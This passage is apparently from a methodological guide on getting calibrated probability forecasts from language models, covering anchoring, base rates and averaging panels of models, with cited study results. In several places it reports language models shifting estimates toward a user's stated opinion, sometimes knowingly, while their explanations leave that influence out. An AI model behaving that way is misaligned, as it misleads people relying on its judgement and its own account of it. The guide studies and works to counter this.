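Delphi, SHELF and IDEA all obtain a private estimate before experts hear from one another. With a single model, the equivalent has three steps.

1. Obtain the neutral estimate in fresh chats and record the average.
2. Give the model that estimate and the questioner's view, and ask for a revised estimate with the reason for any change.
3. Report both estimates and the reason.

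In the example, the neutral estimate is 45%. The analyst then tells the model that the questioner, who has visited the site, says 80%. The model revises its estimate to 52%, and the reason it gives is the questioner's first-hand knowledge. But the first estimate already accounts for the generators seen on that visit, so the revision counts the visit twice unless the questioner saw something else. The analyst can ask whether they did. If so, the analyst should add the new fact to the neutral prompt and repeat the first step. Otherwise, 45% is the better figure, and the extra 7 points are probably echoing.

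Adding the fact to the neutral prompt and running it again is a better check than reading the model's explanation. The explanations that Sicilia and colleagues collected almost never mentioned the user's suggestion, even when it had changed the answer.

The report needs the figures from both steps because the second step reintroduces the influence that the first removed. Christian and Mazor showed each of two models a verdict from a copy of itself that had not been told which side of the dispute was the user's, then asked for a final answer. Both models usually accepted the verdict, but GPT-4.1 did so in 83% of cases when it favoured the user and 76% when it did not. They conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, but the same pattern could also arise if knowing the user's side still had some influence on the final answer. In either case, someone who received only the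 final answer could not detect the bias.

### The first answer as an anchor

When the model revises its estimate, its own first answer is one of the numbers in the prompt. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, measured the influence of a visible first answer. They asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a city, then asked again. The second prompt either showed the first answer or replaced it with "xx". It also gave or withheld advice from a fictitious second model with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%.

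Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 questions under every combination. It changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. With the first answer visible and no advice against it, the model never changed its answer. Part of this difference is due to chance, because a model that isn't shown its first answer may give a different one at random. Showing the answer suppresses this random variation as well as any real reconsideration.

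Kumaran and colleagues also report an opposite error, in which models gave too much weight to advice that contradicted their answer, compared with advice that supported it. A model in the second step may therefore revise its first estimate too little, or revise it too much when the questioner disagrees, and which error is larger could differ between models. The tests used older models and choices between two options, so they cannot show how much seeing the first estimate would limit a model's revision of a probability.

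Whether the model should shift less depends on how informative the questioner's opinion is. In the earlier test, "I'd say 80%" raised the log odds by 0.61 when no first estimate was visible. That shift would move a 45% estimate to 60%, whereas the model moved only to 52% when it could see its first estimate. If the opinion has a likelihood ratio of 1.1, the correct answer is 47%, so seeing the estimate reduced the echoing. With a ratio of 1.75, the correct answer is 59%, and the model updated too little because it could see its estimate. An analyst who isn't sure of the ratio can run the second step with and without the first estimate visible.

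### Asking the model to resist

*Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (Lou and Sun, 2024) reports some of the earliest tests of prompt changes meant to reduce anchoring. Lou and Sun used 62 questions from a game in which people predict everyday events. One was what the temperature in Ottawa would be the following Sunday. The control prompt gave the previous Sunday's temperature, 68°F. A second version added that a player called Tom had predicted 60°F, and a third added that a player called Sally had predicted 76°F. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o answered each version 30 times.

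In 151 of 162 comparisons, the answers were higher when the added numbers were higher. Lou and Sun tried four remedies and judged them all insufficient: step-by-step reasoning, reasoning from general principles, telling the model to ignore the added number, and asking it to reflect on its answer. The models they tested are now outdated. Some of the added numbers were also useful evidence, such as last week's highest and lowest share prices when the question was about next week's price, so an ideal remedy would not have removed every shift.

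More recent evidence suggests that telling a model to ignore something can also make it overcorrect. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, models read about a situation and estimated how likely an outcome was. In separate chats, the prompt revealed that the outcome had happened, then told the model to set this aside and predict from the situation alone. These estimates were lower than the original forecasts in four of the six model set-ups, whereas they should have been higher if the instruction had failed. The drop was about 2 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash with a low reasoning setting and 4 points with a high one. The study does not identify the cause, but GPT-4.1's reversal in the disputes is similar.

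Shapira and colleagues found that warning models about the user's opinion also makes them less willing to follow reliable sources. Leaving the opinion out of the prompt avoids this, because it then contains no general warning that could affect how the model uses the news reports.

### Opposing anchors and the opposite assumption

Lou and Sun recommend giving the model hints from several angles so that no single one dominates. The simplest version puts a low and a high number in the same prompt. If the effects of the questioner's two remarks are additive (log-odds shifts of +0.61 for 80% and −0.44 for 10%), a prompt with both would move the neutral estimate only from 40% to 44%.

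The effects nearly cancel because 40% lies between the anchors. If the neutral estimate were 5%, both anchors would be too high and could pull it upward. To choose balanced anchors, the analyst must already know roughly what the answer should be, and a neutral prompt provides that estimate without any anchors. Opposing anchors may be more useful when the question must include a number, such as whether at least 100 megawatts will be running. The analyst could then ask about several thresholds, some low and some high.

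Another remedy, which psychologists use with people, is to consider the opposite. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, adapt it to a user's stated view. Their measure compares how often a model answers "yes" when the user leans toward yes and when the user leans away from it:

S = log₁₀[(P(yes | user leans toward yes) + τ) / (P(yes | user leans away) + τ)],

where τ is one-millionth and prevents division by zero. If the model says "yes" to 60% of questions in the first case and 30% in the second, S is 0.30. A value of 1 means ten times as many yes answers, and a negative value means that the model moves away from the user's view.

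The measure requires no correct answers, but it is awkward for forecasts because it depends on which outcome counts as "yes". The questioner's two remarks produced estimates of 55% and 30% for an on-time opening, which gives S = 0.26. Stated as probabilities of a late opening, the same estimates are 45% and 70%, which gives S = 0.19. The difference in log odds is 1.05 in both cases.

The remedy begins with ten worked examples. The model then identifies what the user suggests, answers as if the user had suggested the opposite, answers from general knowledge, answers while ignoring the user's assumption, and finally weighs these answers. Bhalla and Gligorić tested this remedy on contested questions, such as whether video games make children smarter. When the user sounded certain, S fell from 1.40 to 0.02 for Claude Opus 4.6. It fell to 0.06 for Llama 4 Scout, although a plain instruction not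 to be sycophantic had made that model worse. Claude Haiku 4.5, which already tended to move away from the user's view, moved further away, with S reaching −0.37.

Bhalla and Gligorić report that the remedy did not suppress responses to genuine evidence, which would be an advantage over plain instructions. But it combines the opposite assumption with examples, written reasoning and an instruction, while the models without it had to answer in a single token. Its success therefore doesn't show that considering the opposite caused the improvement. The remedy also leaves the user's view in the prompt and can overcorrect, as it did with Haiku. It is a reasonable choice for a chat system that must answer a user's message as written, but an analyst who can edit the message needs it less.

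### Asking for several estimates at once

Anchoring might have less effect if the model had to consider several possible answers. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* tested this idea on five kinds of bias. It compared a single direct estimate with a weighted average of five estimates, as in the test by Jhang described earlier. One question described a keen birdwatcher called Tomasz and asked how likely he was to drive a long-haul truck and belong to a birdwatching club. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct estimate was 2%. Its five estimates ranged from 0.5% to 5% and averaged 1.9%.

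The other set-ups were Claude Sonnet 5.5, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3 8B and Gemini 3.8 Flash with low and high reasoning settings. The table gives the main effects of asking for five estimates. The hindsight test is the one described above. The study also measured how well models used an outcome when they were supposed to.

| Test | Effect of asking for five estimates |
|---|---|
| Anchoring on a random number | Index fell from 0.95 to 0.34 in Qwen3 8B and rose from 0.04 to 0.20 in gpt-oss-120b |
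| Hindsight, with an instruction to set the outcome aside | Gemini 3.8 Flash (high) went from 4.0 points below its original forecast to 0.5 above |
| Probability of an outcome the prompt says has happened | Error rose by 10.7 points in gpt-oss-120b and fell by 4.2 in Sonnet 5.5 |
| Combining a base rate with a test result | Error rose by 1.0 point in Sonnet 5.5 and 0.6 in Qwen3 8B, and fell slightly in GPT-6.1 Sol |
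| Rating "A and B" as more likely than "B" | No confirmed change |
| Favouring a current or default option | No confirmed change |

The study specified 45 tests in advance, covering both the biases and the effect of the format. Eleven showed a reliable effect, but only one effect was clearly large enough to matter by the study's standard, the 10.7-point increase in gpt-oss-120b's error. The two anchoring results are descriptive averages from outside these tests. Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol barely anchored on random numbers in the direct format, so the remedy had little anchoring to reduce.

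The five-estimate format also weakened some justified shifts. One prompt in the test of default options included advice from an independent adviser who had reviewed the person's circumstances. This advice moved the estimates a long way in the direct format, but it moved them less in the five-estimate format for gpt-oss-120b and both Gemini set-ups.

In four set-ups, asking for several related probabilities in one request instead of separate chats lowered the estimate for "A and B" relative to "B" by 2.3 to 3.4 points. Separate chats keep one answer from anchoring the next, but they prevent the model from seeing the logical connections between questions. An analyst who wants to avoid anchoring and keep the estimates consistent can collect them separately and check their consistency afterwards.

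Follow-up experiments tested possible improvements to the format. A small pilot suggested that models should state a best estimate before the five and list the five in ascending order. A larger test with four models found no significant overall benefit from either change. The same test also replaced the usual scale of 0 to 100 with scales of 0 to 13 and 0 to 15, which makes percentages harder to copy from the prompt. On problems stated in percentages, the share of responses that repeated one of the problem's numbers fell from 31% to between 1% and 2%, but the average error rose by almost 7 points.

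The last experiment separated the effect of asking for weights from the effect of using them. The same four models (Qwen3 8B, Gemma 4 26B, Nemotron 3.5 120B and Spark X2.6) worked on problems with exact answers. Some problems required updating a probability with new evidence, and others required calculating the overall chance of success from success or failure rates for two groups.

| Request | Average error, updating | Average error, group rates | Gap between success and failure wording |
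|---|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.1 points | 7.9 points | 9.2 points |
| Step-by-step arithmetic | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Several estimates without weights | 7.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.5 | 2.1 | 4.0 |

Asking for weights increased all three errors by 2 to 4 points. The request itself caused this increase, since the errors changed by less than 0.1 points when the program ignored the weights and took a simple average of the same estimates. The apparent benefit of weighted estimates over a single estimate on group rates came largely from Gemma.

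Step-by-step arithmetic worked almost perfectly here, although Lou and Sun had found step-by-step reasoning insufficient against anchoring. The models and tasks were different. These problems contained every number needed for the answer, so the wording could not affect a correct calculation. By contrast, the two news reports about the data centre do not give the rate at which such projects open on time, so the model has nothing definite to calculate from.

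## Asking for the base rate first

The news reports don't give the base rate, so it has to come from past projects. A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. Many good human forecasters start with a base rate and adjust it for what is special about the case. An analyst can have a model do the same, but the benefit depends heavily on where the rate comes from.

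### The procedure

1. Describe the kind of event to the model in a fresh chat, without the details of the case, and ask for two or three reference classes.
2. Find out how many cases each class contains and in how many of them the event happened.
3. Choose the closest class that has enough cases, and write down its base rate and the reason for choosing it.
4. Add the evidence one piece at a time, writing down how far each piece changes the estimate and why.

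In the data-centre example, the analyst tells the model only that a company has promised to open a large data centre in about three months. The model suggests three reference classes, and the analyst looks up the counts.

| Reference class | Finished on time | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Large commercial buildings | 180 of 400 | 45% |
| Data centres of similar size, three months before the promised date | 12 of 40 | 30% |
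| The same company's earlier data centres | 2 of 3 | 67% |

The company's own record is the closest match, but three projects are too few, so the analyst uses the 40 data centres. Their base rate of 30% gives odds of 12/28, or 0.43.

One of the news reports mentions that most of the servers have arrived. Suppose a larger set of construction records shows that most of the servers had arrived by the same stage in 70% of the projects that finished on time and 45% of those that finished late. The likelihood ratio is 0.70/0.45, or 1.56. Multiplying the odds of 0.43 by 1.56 gives odds of 0.67, or a probability of 40%.

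The same calculation is easier to follow with counts of projects. Out of 200 projects with this base rate, 60 finish on time and 140 late. The servers have arrived by this stage in 42 of the 60 on-time projects and 63 of the 140 late ones. So 42 of the 105 projects with servers in place, or 40%, finish on time.

The result equals the model's earlier neutral estimate, but anyone who receives it can now check each part and see how uncertain the estimate is. With only 40 projects, the 95% confidence interval for the base rate runs from about 18% to 45%. Adjusting both ends for the evidence about the servers gives 26% and 56%.

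A crowd forecast or market price can also serve as the starting value, but it probably already reflects the news about the servers, so the analyst should not adjust it for that news again.

### Base-rate neglect

People often ignore the base rate once they have specific evidence. In the example, someone might reason that 70% of punctual projects had their servers by this stage, so this one has a 70% chance of being punctual. That overlooks how many late projects had their servers too. *CogBias* (2026), a study of cognitive biases in language models, cites meta-analyses that find this neglect in many groups of people. It also cites work by Gigerenzer and Hoffrage showing that people make the mistake less often with whole-number counts, like those for the 200 projects, than with percentages.

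Starting with the base rate has a forecaster make one estimate before the details of the case can distract them. Project planners call this reference-class forecasting. It should help particularly with deadlines, because the results of finished projects reflect every step that went wrong, including those nobody would have thought to list.

The evidence that base rates make human forecasters more accurate is suggestive. *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues, 2024) cites forecasting tournaments in which Mellers, Tetlock and others found that some people were consistently more accurate than their peers, and that certain strategies correlated with accuracy. Such a correlation could arise because able forecasters both know more and like base rates. Training courses for forecasters teach comparison classes, but usually together with other techniques,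 so better scores after a course would not show how much the comparison classes contributed.

Language models can neglect base rates too. *CogBias* cites a 2024 study by Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi in which GPT-4 neglected them about as often as people do. It also cites earlier work in which giving the figures as whole-number counts helped models, as it helps people. Newer models seem to use base rates better when they reason. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) found that two models used base rates quite accurately when asked to reason. The same models then judged a person who did this to be incompetent and immoral. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* found that asking for several weighted estimates did not consistently help with base-rate problems. For a real forecast, finding a sound base rate is probably harder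 for a model than using one.

### Adding an instruction to the prompt

The simplest version of the procedure is a sentence telling the model to think of a base rate. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 38 prompts on four models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B. The models answered 100 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench, such as whether a French weather station would record a higher temperature in a week's time. All the outcomes became known in December 2024, after the models' training data ended.

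The control prompt asked only for a probability, and the other 37 added or changed an instruction. One, "Base Rate First", asked how often similar events had happened and told the model to adjust from that frequency. Another asked in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur. The prompts contained no counts or news, so the models had to supply both from memory.

The table shows some of the results. A negative change in the Brier score is an improvement. With the control prompt, the forecasts were on average 13.4 points from 50%.

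| Instruction | Change in Brier score | Average distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Count the event among 100 similar cases | −0.014 | 15.2 points |
| Start from the base rate | −0.011 | 15.9 |
| Reason step by step | −0.011 | 17.2 |
| Weigh several reference classes | −0.004 | 13.9 |
| Avoid the influence of initial values | +0.001 | 11.9 |
| Update a prior with Bayes' rule | +0.030 | 19.9 |
| Propose five answers and select the best | +0.033 | 17.5 |

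Only the two harmful effects at the bottom were statistically significant after a correction for the number of prompts. Without that correction, about two out of 37 useless prompts would appear to have an effect at the 5% level by chance. The published adjusted p-value for both base-rate prompts, 0.774, looks too high, because the z-scores beside it suggest that the p-values were corrected twice. A single correction gives about 0.13 for the prompt about 100 similar cases and 0.25 for "Base Rate First", so neither is significant. Both were significant in a simpler analysis, with improvements of 0.019 and 0.016, but that analysis treats four models' answers to the same question as independent.

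Even if the improvement is real, it is small. The models' average Brier scores were between 0.21 and 0.23, not much better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Part of the gain may also come from lowering forecasts overall, since "Base Rate First" reduced the average forecast from 45.3% to 42.8%. If 35% of the events happened, subtracting 2.5 percentage points from every control forecast would improve the Brier score by about 0.005 without better judgement on any individual question.

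The instruction against anchoring was to avoid being influenced by initial values or assumptions and to focus only on the evidence provided. It kept forecasts closer to 50% than any other prompt and left accuracy almost unchanged. The closeness to 50% may be a side effect of the instruction, possibly because the prompt provided no evidence to focus on. The questions had no planted anchor, so this result does not show whether the instruction reduces anchoring.

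The failure of the Bayesian prompt is more worrying because its instructions resemble the procedure above. The models had to start with a prior probability and update it after each piece of information. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that they imitated Bayesian updating without being able to do it properly. The models had to make up the prior, the evidence and its strength in a single reply, and their forecasts were further from 50% than with any other prompt. Such confidence hurts accuracy on questions the models know little about.

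A second study used the same 100 questions and added two early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. It tested 18 longer prompts, including combinations of the more promising instructions, prompts from other papers and prompts generated by OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools. Reusing the questions should have favoured the combinations, but none significantly improved accuracy. Combining "Base Rate First" with step-by-step reasoning changed the Brier score by 0.000, and combining it with the 100 similar cases changed it by −0.004. The best result, −0.009, came from a prompt that also asked for pros and cons and for imagined histories of success and failure.

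One prompt in the second study did significantly worse than the control, by 0.023. Expert human forecasters wrote this prompt, which asked the model for the odds of the event, then for two or three related statements and the odds if each were true, and finally for an overall figure. Results for the reasoning models were largely the same as for the others. All six models are now old, and newer ones may use such instructions better.

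An experiment by Pratt and colleagues with PaLM 2, an even older model from Google, had a worse outcome. The model forecast 78 events from a prediction market for Google employees. Its Brier score was 0.122 with a plain prompt and 0.156 when it worked through base rates first. Pratt and colleagues suspected that the plain prompt did well only because it produced low probabilities and most events did not happen, so they recalculated the scores with equal weight on events that happened and events that did not. The base-rate prompt still scored worse, at 0.254 against 0.196, and came last among the strategies. Nearly all of the loss was on events that did happen, which suggests that the model's base rates led it to give those events too low a probability.

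### Systems that find or compute the base rate

In these experiments, the base rate came from the model's memory. Two systems from 2026 obtain it from data instead.

Murphy gave a search-based system the historical frequency for each type of question, such as how often a given kind of data series rises. He reports that this had a negligible effect because the system found better data by searching. For example, a share's own price history is more informative than the average for all shares.

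The frequencies were still useful without a language model. Murphy used them alone as forecasts on 200 questions about data series. Their Brier score, converted from his scale, was about 0.17, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50% and 0.14 for the full system. Only one of the three competing systems he examined was significantly better than the frequencies. Anyone offering a model's forecast should therefore compare it with the base rate alone.

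Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, built a system that separates the starting probability from the later adjustments. It first looks for a suitable quantitative model, searches for the inputs which that model needs, and computes a base probability with code. If no quantitative model fits, it makes a qualitative estimate. It then looks for factors that the base probability leaves out, gives each a multiplier, and computes

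final odds = base odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ,

where each LR is the system's estimate of a likelihood ratio.

One question was whether Apple's shares would close above $300 on a day when the latest price was $296.71. The system computed a base probability of 23.6% from the usual size of daily price movements. It then applied multipliers of 0.85 for falling stock-index futures, 0.78 because the shares had repeatedly risen above $300 and fallen back, and 1.12 for good company results. The final estimate was 19%, and the shares closed below $300. Three systems that wrote long research reports about the same question gave 75%, 45% and 43%. A single example is weak evidence, but it shows that a reader can easily see how the system reached its estimate.

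Cao and colleagues compared their system with an ordinary search-based one on up to 831 questions, using GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Their system scored better with every model on all three question sets. With GPT-5.4, the Brier score fell from 0.134 to 0.123 on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and from 0.103 to 0.087 on questions from Kalshi, another prediction market. All the outcomes became known within a week of the forecast. Many questions concerned share prices, for which good formulas exist, but there is no such formula for a question about a building site three months from completion.

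Parts of the system were also removed one at a time, using GPT-5.4 on 37 events. The scope check tests whether the base probability already includes a factor, and the independence check tests whether two factors have the same underlying cause.

| Version | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Base probability alone | 0.0802 |
| Full system | 0.0764 |
| Without the scope check | 0.0817 |
| Without the independence check | 0.0824 |
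| Model weighs the factors in prose | 0.0815 |
| Factors add or subtract percentage points | 0.0807 |

Most of the accuracy came from the base probability. Adjusting it helped only in the full system, and the other four versions scored slightly worse than the unadjusted base probability. With such tiny differences and only 37 events, the order could easily change in a larger test. On 369 questions about whether a value would cross a threshold, the adjustments again had a modest effect, improving the score from 0.098 to 0.094.

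The order of the steps also seemed to matter. When the system searched freely before choosing a quantitative model, it made 23.9 searches per question instead of 11.7, and its base probability scored worse (0.088 instead of 0.080). This fits the advice to choose the reference class before looking at the details.

The system records every multiplier, so Cao and colleagues could compare them with later events. For questions about share prices, 73% of the adjustments were in the right direction and 66% were about the right size. Overstated adjustments were much more common than understated ones. A language model rated the adjustments after the outcomes were known, so hindsight may have biased the ratings. The system included 74% of the relevant factors it could have found at the time.

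These results are more encouraging than those for the Bayesian prompt or Murphy's explicit updating, which did worse than letting the model revise its estimate directly. The studies differ in too many ways to identify the reason, but Cao and colleagues' system had data for its starting point, did the arithmetic in code and used only a few factors that had passed both checks. The Bayesian prompt had none of these features, and Murphy's method applied a ratio to every batch of search results.

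### Failures and how to check for them

A model may invent the base rate. In one of Murphy's examples, the question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. After one search, the model wrote that attempts to rename places usually fail, put the base rate below 1% and estimated 5%. In the next step, it factored in the US president's order to change the name and Google Maps' decision to adopt it, and raised its estimate to 65%, multiplying the odds by 35. The website did not make the change in time, so a low estimate was reasonable, but the "below 1%" was not based on a count of past cases and came from a reference class that did not account for the president's order.

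The analyst can check a base rate by asking the model for the individual cases behind it, with a source for each, and looking up a sample. If the model cannot list any cases, the analyst can ask for the rate in several fresh chats. Answers ranging from 15% to 60% would show that the model is guessing. Similar answers would be weaker evidence of accuracy than they seem, because runs of one model tend to share their errors.

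A questioner may also choose the reference class that suits them. The optimist in the example would naturally point to the company's own record, 2 out of 3. The news about the servers then raises the estimate from 67% to 76%, close to the questioner's original 80%. With the 45% base rate for commercial buildings, the same news raises it only to 56%. The choice of class matters more than the evidence in this example, and it can bring back an opinion that the analyst removed from the prompt.

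To guard against this, the analyst should choose the reference classes before seeing the counts or anyone's opinion, and report the final estimate for each class. If 40%, 56% and 76% all seem defensible, the person using the forecast needs to know that. A small but relevant class can still contribute. For example, the analyst might treat the 30% base rate as 3 successes in 10 imagined earlier projects by the company, then add its actual record of 2 in 3, which gives 5 in 13, or 38%. The 10 is a judgement about how much weight to give the wider class, so it should also be fixed in advance.

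The same evidence can be counted twice. If the 40 data centres had been chosen because most of their servers had already arrived, the base rate would include that fact, and multiplying the odds by 1.56 would count it again. Two pieces of evidence can also overlap. Suppose backup generators were running by this stage in 55% of on-time projects and 45% of late ones. That ratio of 1.22 would raise the estimate from 40% to 45%, as the model did when the analyst added the questioner's sighting. But servers and generators both arrive when a building is nearly finished. Among projects that already had their servers, the generators might have been running in 55% of the on-time ones and 52% of the late ones. The ratio would then be only 1.06, and the estimate should rise to 41%.

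Cao and colleagues' scope and independence checks address these two problems. For each piece of evidence, the analyst can ask whether the cases in the reference class already had it, and whether it would be surprising given the evidence already used. If records exist, it is best to calculate each ratio only from cases that share the earlier evidence. If they don't, the analyst can merge related facts into one factor.

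Finally, the base rate is a number in the prompt, so the model may anchor on it. Because the base rate should influence the estimate, too much influence is harder to recognise. The analyst can run the prompt with a base rate of 30% and again with 50%, keeping the evidence and its likelihood ratio of 1.56 the same. The correct answers are 40% and 61%. A model that answers 33% and 53% has moved only 0.12 to 0.14 in log odds from each starting point, when the evidence justified a move of 0.44. The analyst can also try a rate from an irrelevant class, such as the share of restaurants that survive their first year, which should not change the estimate. A model can also adjust too much, and in Cao and colleagues' audit the model did so more often than it adjusted too little.

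## Collecting independent estimates and combining them

The analyst in the data-centre example now sends the neutral prompt to five different models, each in a fresh chat, and gets answers of 25%, 35%, 40%, 45% and 60%. Averaging these estimates reduces the error only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

### What separate chats leave in common

For averaging, two estimates are independent if the error in one doesn't help predict the error in the other. Fresh chats stop one panellist's answer from influencing another's, as the private first round does in Delphi and IDEA, but the panellists' errors can still be correlated. Models trained on much the same text may share a mistaken belief, for example that technology companies usually meet their deadlines. All five models read the same two news reports, so a misinformed reporter misleads them all. A leading question also pushes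 every panellist in the same direction.

An example number in a prompt may anchor a model's estimate, and this can be easy to overlook. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models for probabilities with a prompt that used 0.73 to illustrate the answer format. All 15 saw that number just before answering. Douven tested only one wording, so the results cannot show whether the number acted as an anchor. An analyst can avoid the risk by describing the format without an example.

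### Ways to make panellists differ

Running one model several times is the easiest way to form a panel, but it adds little. As noted earlier, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found that thirty runs were worth about 1.1 independent estimates. Runs varied almost independently around each model's average answer to a question, with correlations between −0.01 and +0.03, but the average answers were themselves wrong, and more runs could not correct them.

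Repeating the estimate helps more if evidence is gathered separately for each run, as in the news-searching system built by Alur and colleagues. On their 1,610 market questions, the Brier score improved sharply as the number of runs rose from one to five, and slightly from five to 15.

Rewording the question can cancel errors that come from a particular phrase, such as asking about an on-time opening rather than a late one. It probably does little to correct a model's mistaken beliefs. In the study of small models, some runs used different versions of the prompt, and differences between runs accounted for at most 11% of the error variance in the six models affected. Deliberately varied wordings might have a larger effect.

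A persona, such as a sceptical construction engineer, changes what the model emphasises but gives it no new knowledge. It can widen the spread of estimates without making them more informative, since a model told to be a pessimist may just give a lower number. Personas may also do little to reduce anchoring. In the experiment with gpt-oss-120B described earlier, making the persona more or less agreeable made little difference.

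Using separately trained base models, rather than different prompts for the same one, usually offers the most variety. But separate development doesn't guarantee independent errors. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examined 28 models that forecast COVID-19 cases, none of them language models. Combining them improved accuracy by 34%, compared with 97% in the paper's calculation for independent errors.

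An analyst can use several of these methods together, for example by running each of five models ten times with two wordings. Averaging within each model before combining across models is then best, so that a model with more usable answers does not get more weight.

### How many estimates a panel is worth

The formula used earlier for the number of independent estimates follows from the variance of an average. If the errors of n panellists all have variance σ² and an average correlation of r, the variance of their average error is

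σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n.

The average of m independent estimates would have an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r].

If r is 0.6, the five data-centre estimates are equivalent to 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent ones. Adding panellists soon stops helping, because m cannot exceed 1/r, which is 1.67 here. A hundred panellists would give an m of 1.66. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a similar ceiling for panels of models that judge other models' work.

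Recent measurements of r vary with the task. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measured how strongly frontier models tend to get the same test questions wrong. The next table compares its results with the correlations given earlier from the small-model study and *The Oracle's Fingerprint*.

| Study | Errors compared | Mean correlation | Most independent estimates possible |
|---|---|---|---|
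| *Shared Item-Level Error* | Numerical estimates, same small model | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error* | Numerical estimates, different small models | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | Forecasts, three companies | 0.77 | 1.3 |
| *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* | Wrong answers, easier tests | 0.46 | 2.2 |
| *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* | Wrong answers, harder test | 0.38 | 2.6 |

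The forecasting figure probably exaggerates how alike the models' judgement is. When an event with a true chance of 50% happens, every sensible forecast turns out too low, so the errors correlate even if the panellists misjudged the question in unrelated ways. Suppose five panellists' estimates of that 50% chance vary independently around it with a standard deviation of 10 points. Their errors against the outcome correlate at 0.96, so the panel counts as only 1.03 estimates under the formula, even though averaging removes four-fifths of the variance due to misjudgement. For the same reason, the 0.1 to 0.3 reported for human forecasters is comparable with 0.77 only if it also comes from yes-or-no outcomes. Estimates of fixed quantities, as in the small-model study, don't have this problem.

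An average correlation can also understate how often all the models are wrong together. On the easier tests in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, all the models were wrong on 3.3% of questions, while a calculation from the average correlation predicted 0.1%. On the harder test, the figures were 3.0% and 0.5%. The paper cautions that this comparison overstates the gap and rests on few cases, but unanimous agreement still seems weaker evidence than the average correlation implies.

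### Averaging the estimates

The simplest ways to combine estimates are the mean, the median and the log-odds average. To calculate the log-odds average, the analyst converts each probability to log odds, averages them and converts the result back to a probability. The five data-centre estimates have a mean of 41%, a median of 40% and a log-odds average of 40.5%.

The choice of method matters more when one panellist is nearly certain. If the highest estimate were 99% instead of 60%, the median would still be 40%, but the mean would be 49% and the log-odds average would be 61%. The median is therefore safer when some answers may be careless. The log-odds average makes sense only if panellists have good reasons for their extreme probabilities.

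The Brier score of the mean is never worse than the average of the panellists' own scores. If the centre misses its date, the five panellists score 0.182 on average, and their mean of 41% scores 0.168. The difference, 0.013, is the variance of the five estimates, and it would be the same if the centre opened on time. Disagreement isn't valuable in itself, because adding random noise to the estimates would increase the gain from averaging only by making the individual forecasts worse.

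None of these averages removes a bias that all the panellists share. If the analyst had left "I'd say 80%" in the prompt, and it had raised every panellist's log odds by 0.61, the shift measured earlier, every average would have risen too.

| | Five estimates | Mean | Median | Log-odds average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | 25, 35, 40, 45, 60% | 41% | 40% | 40.5% |
| With "I'd say 80%" | 38, 50, 55, 60, 73% | 55% | 55% | 56% |

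Every average rises by about 15 points. The estimates still span 35 points, so the analyst cannot detect the shift from the amount of disagreement. A shift of the same size on every question would not change the error correlation either, because calculating a correlation subtracts each panellist's average error first. The analyst can detect it by running the whole panel with and without the remark, as in the paired-prompt test.

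### Crowds of models

In the first study in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger and colleagues tested a mixed panel of 12 models on 31 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament between October 2023 and January 2024. They asked each model three times, within 48 hours of a question opening, and used the median forecast. The median beat a constant forecast of 50%, and its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the median forecast from a crowd of 925 people. With only 31 questions, though, the test could have missed a modest difference.

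Several of the 12 models were closely related, including GPT-4 with and without web search, PaLM 2 and a chat system built on it, and Llama 2 70B and a variant of it. The average forecast was significantly above 50%, although almost half the events did not happen. If many models overestimate the chance of "yes", taking the median does not remove the bias.

Douven tested newer models and more ways of combining their estimates. The 15 models ranged from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and none could search the web. The main test used 94 questions from the prediction market Manifold, all decided after the models' training data ended. Douven compared simple averages with two methods trained on 160 earlier questions: logistic regression, which gives each model a fixed weight, and a small neural network.

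| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Median of 15 models | 0.343 |
| Mean of 15 models | 0.313 |
| Neural network | 0.264 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 |
| Logistic regression | 0.241 |

Both learned methods beat every individual model. But a constant forecast of 50%, which Douven doesn't include in this comparison, would have beaten everything except the logistic regression. The models were confident about events they knew little about, and averaging their forecasts did not correct this.

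Douven attributes the learned methods' advantage to differences in the models' errors. The logistic regression tended to give larger weights to models whose errors were less correlated with those of the other models, and its weights were almost unrelated to the models' accuracy. Nine of the 15 weights were negative, so a higher forecast from one of those models lowered the combined forecast.

Much of the gain may come from keeping estimates close to 50%, however. Douven also found a simple formula that subtracts Claude Haiku 4.5's probability from Gemini Pro's and converts the difference to a probability. It scored 0.243 on the 94 questions. Its output always lies between 27% and 73%, which protects it from confident mistakes. The data used to find the formula included 48 of those questions. A fairer test would compare these methods with the mean moved toward 50% by an amount chosen using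 earlier questions.

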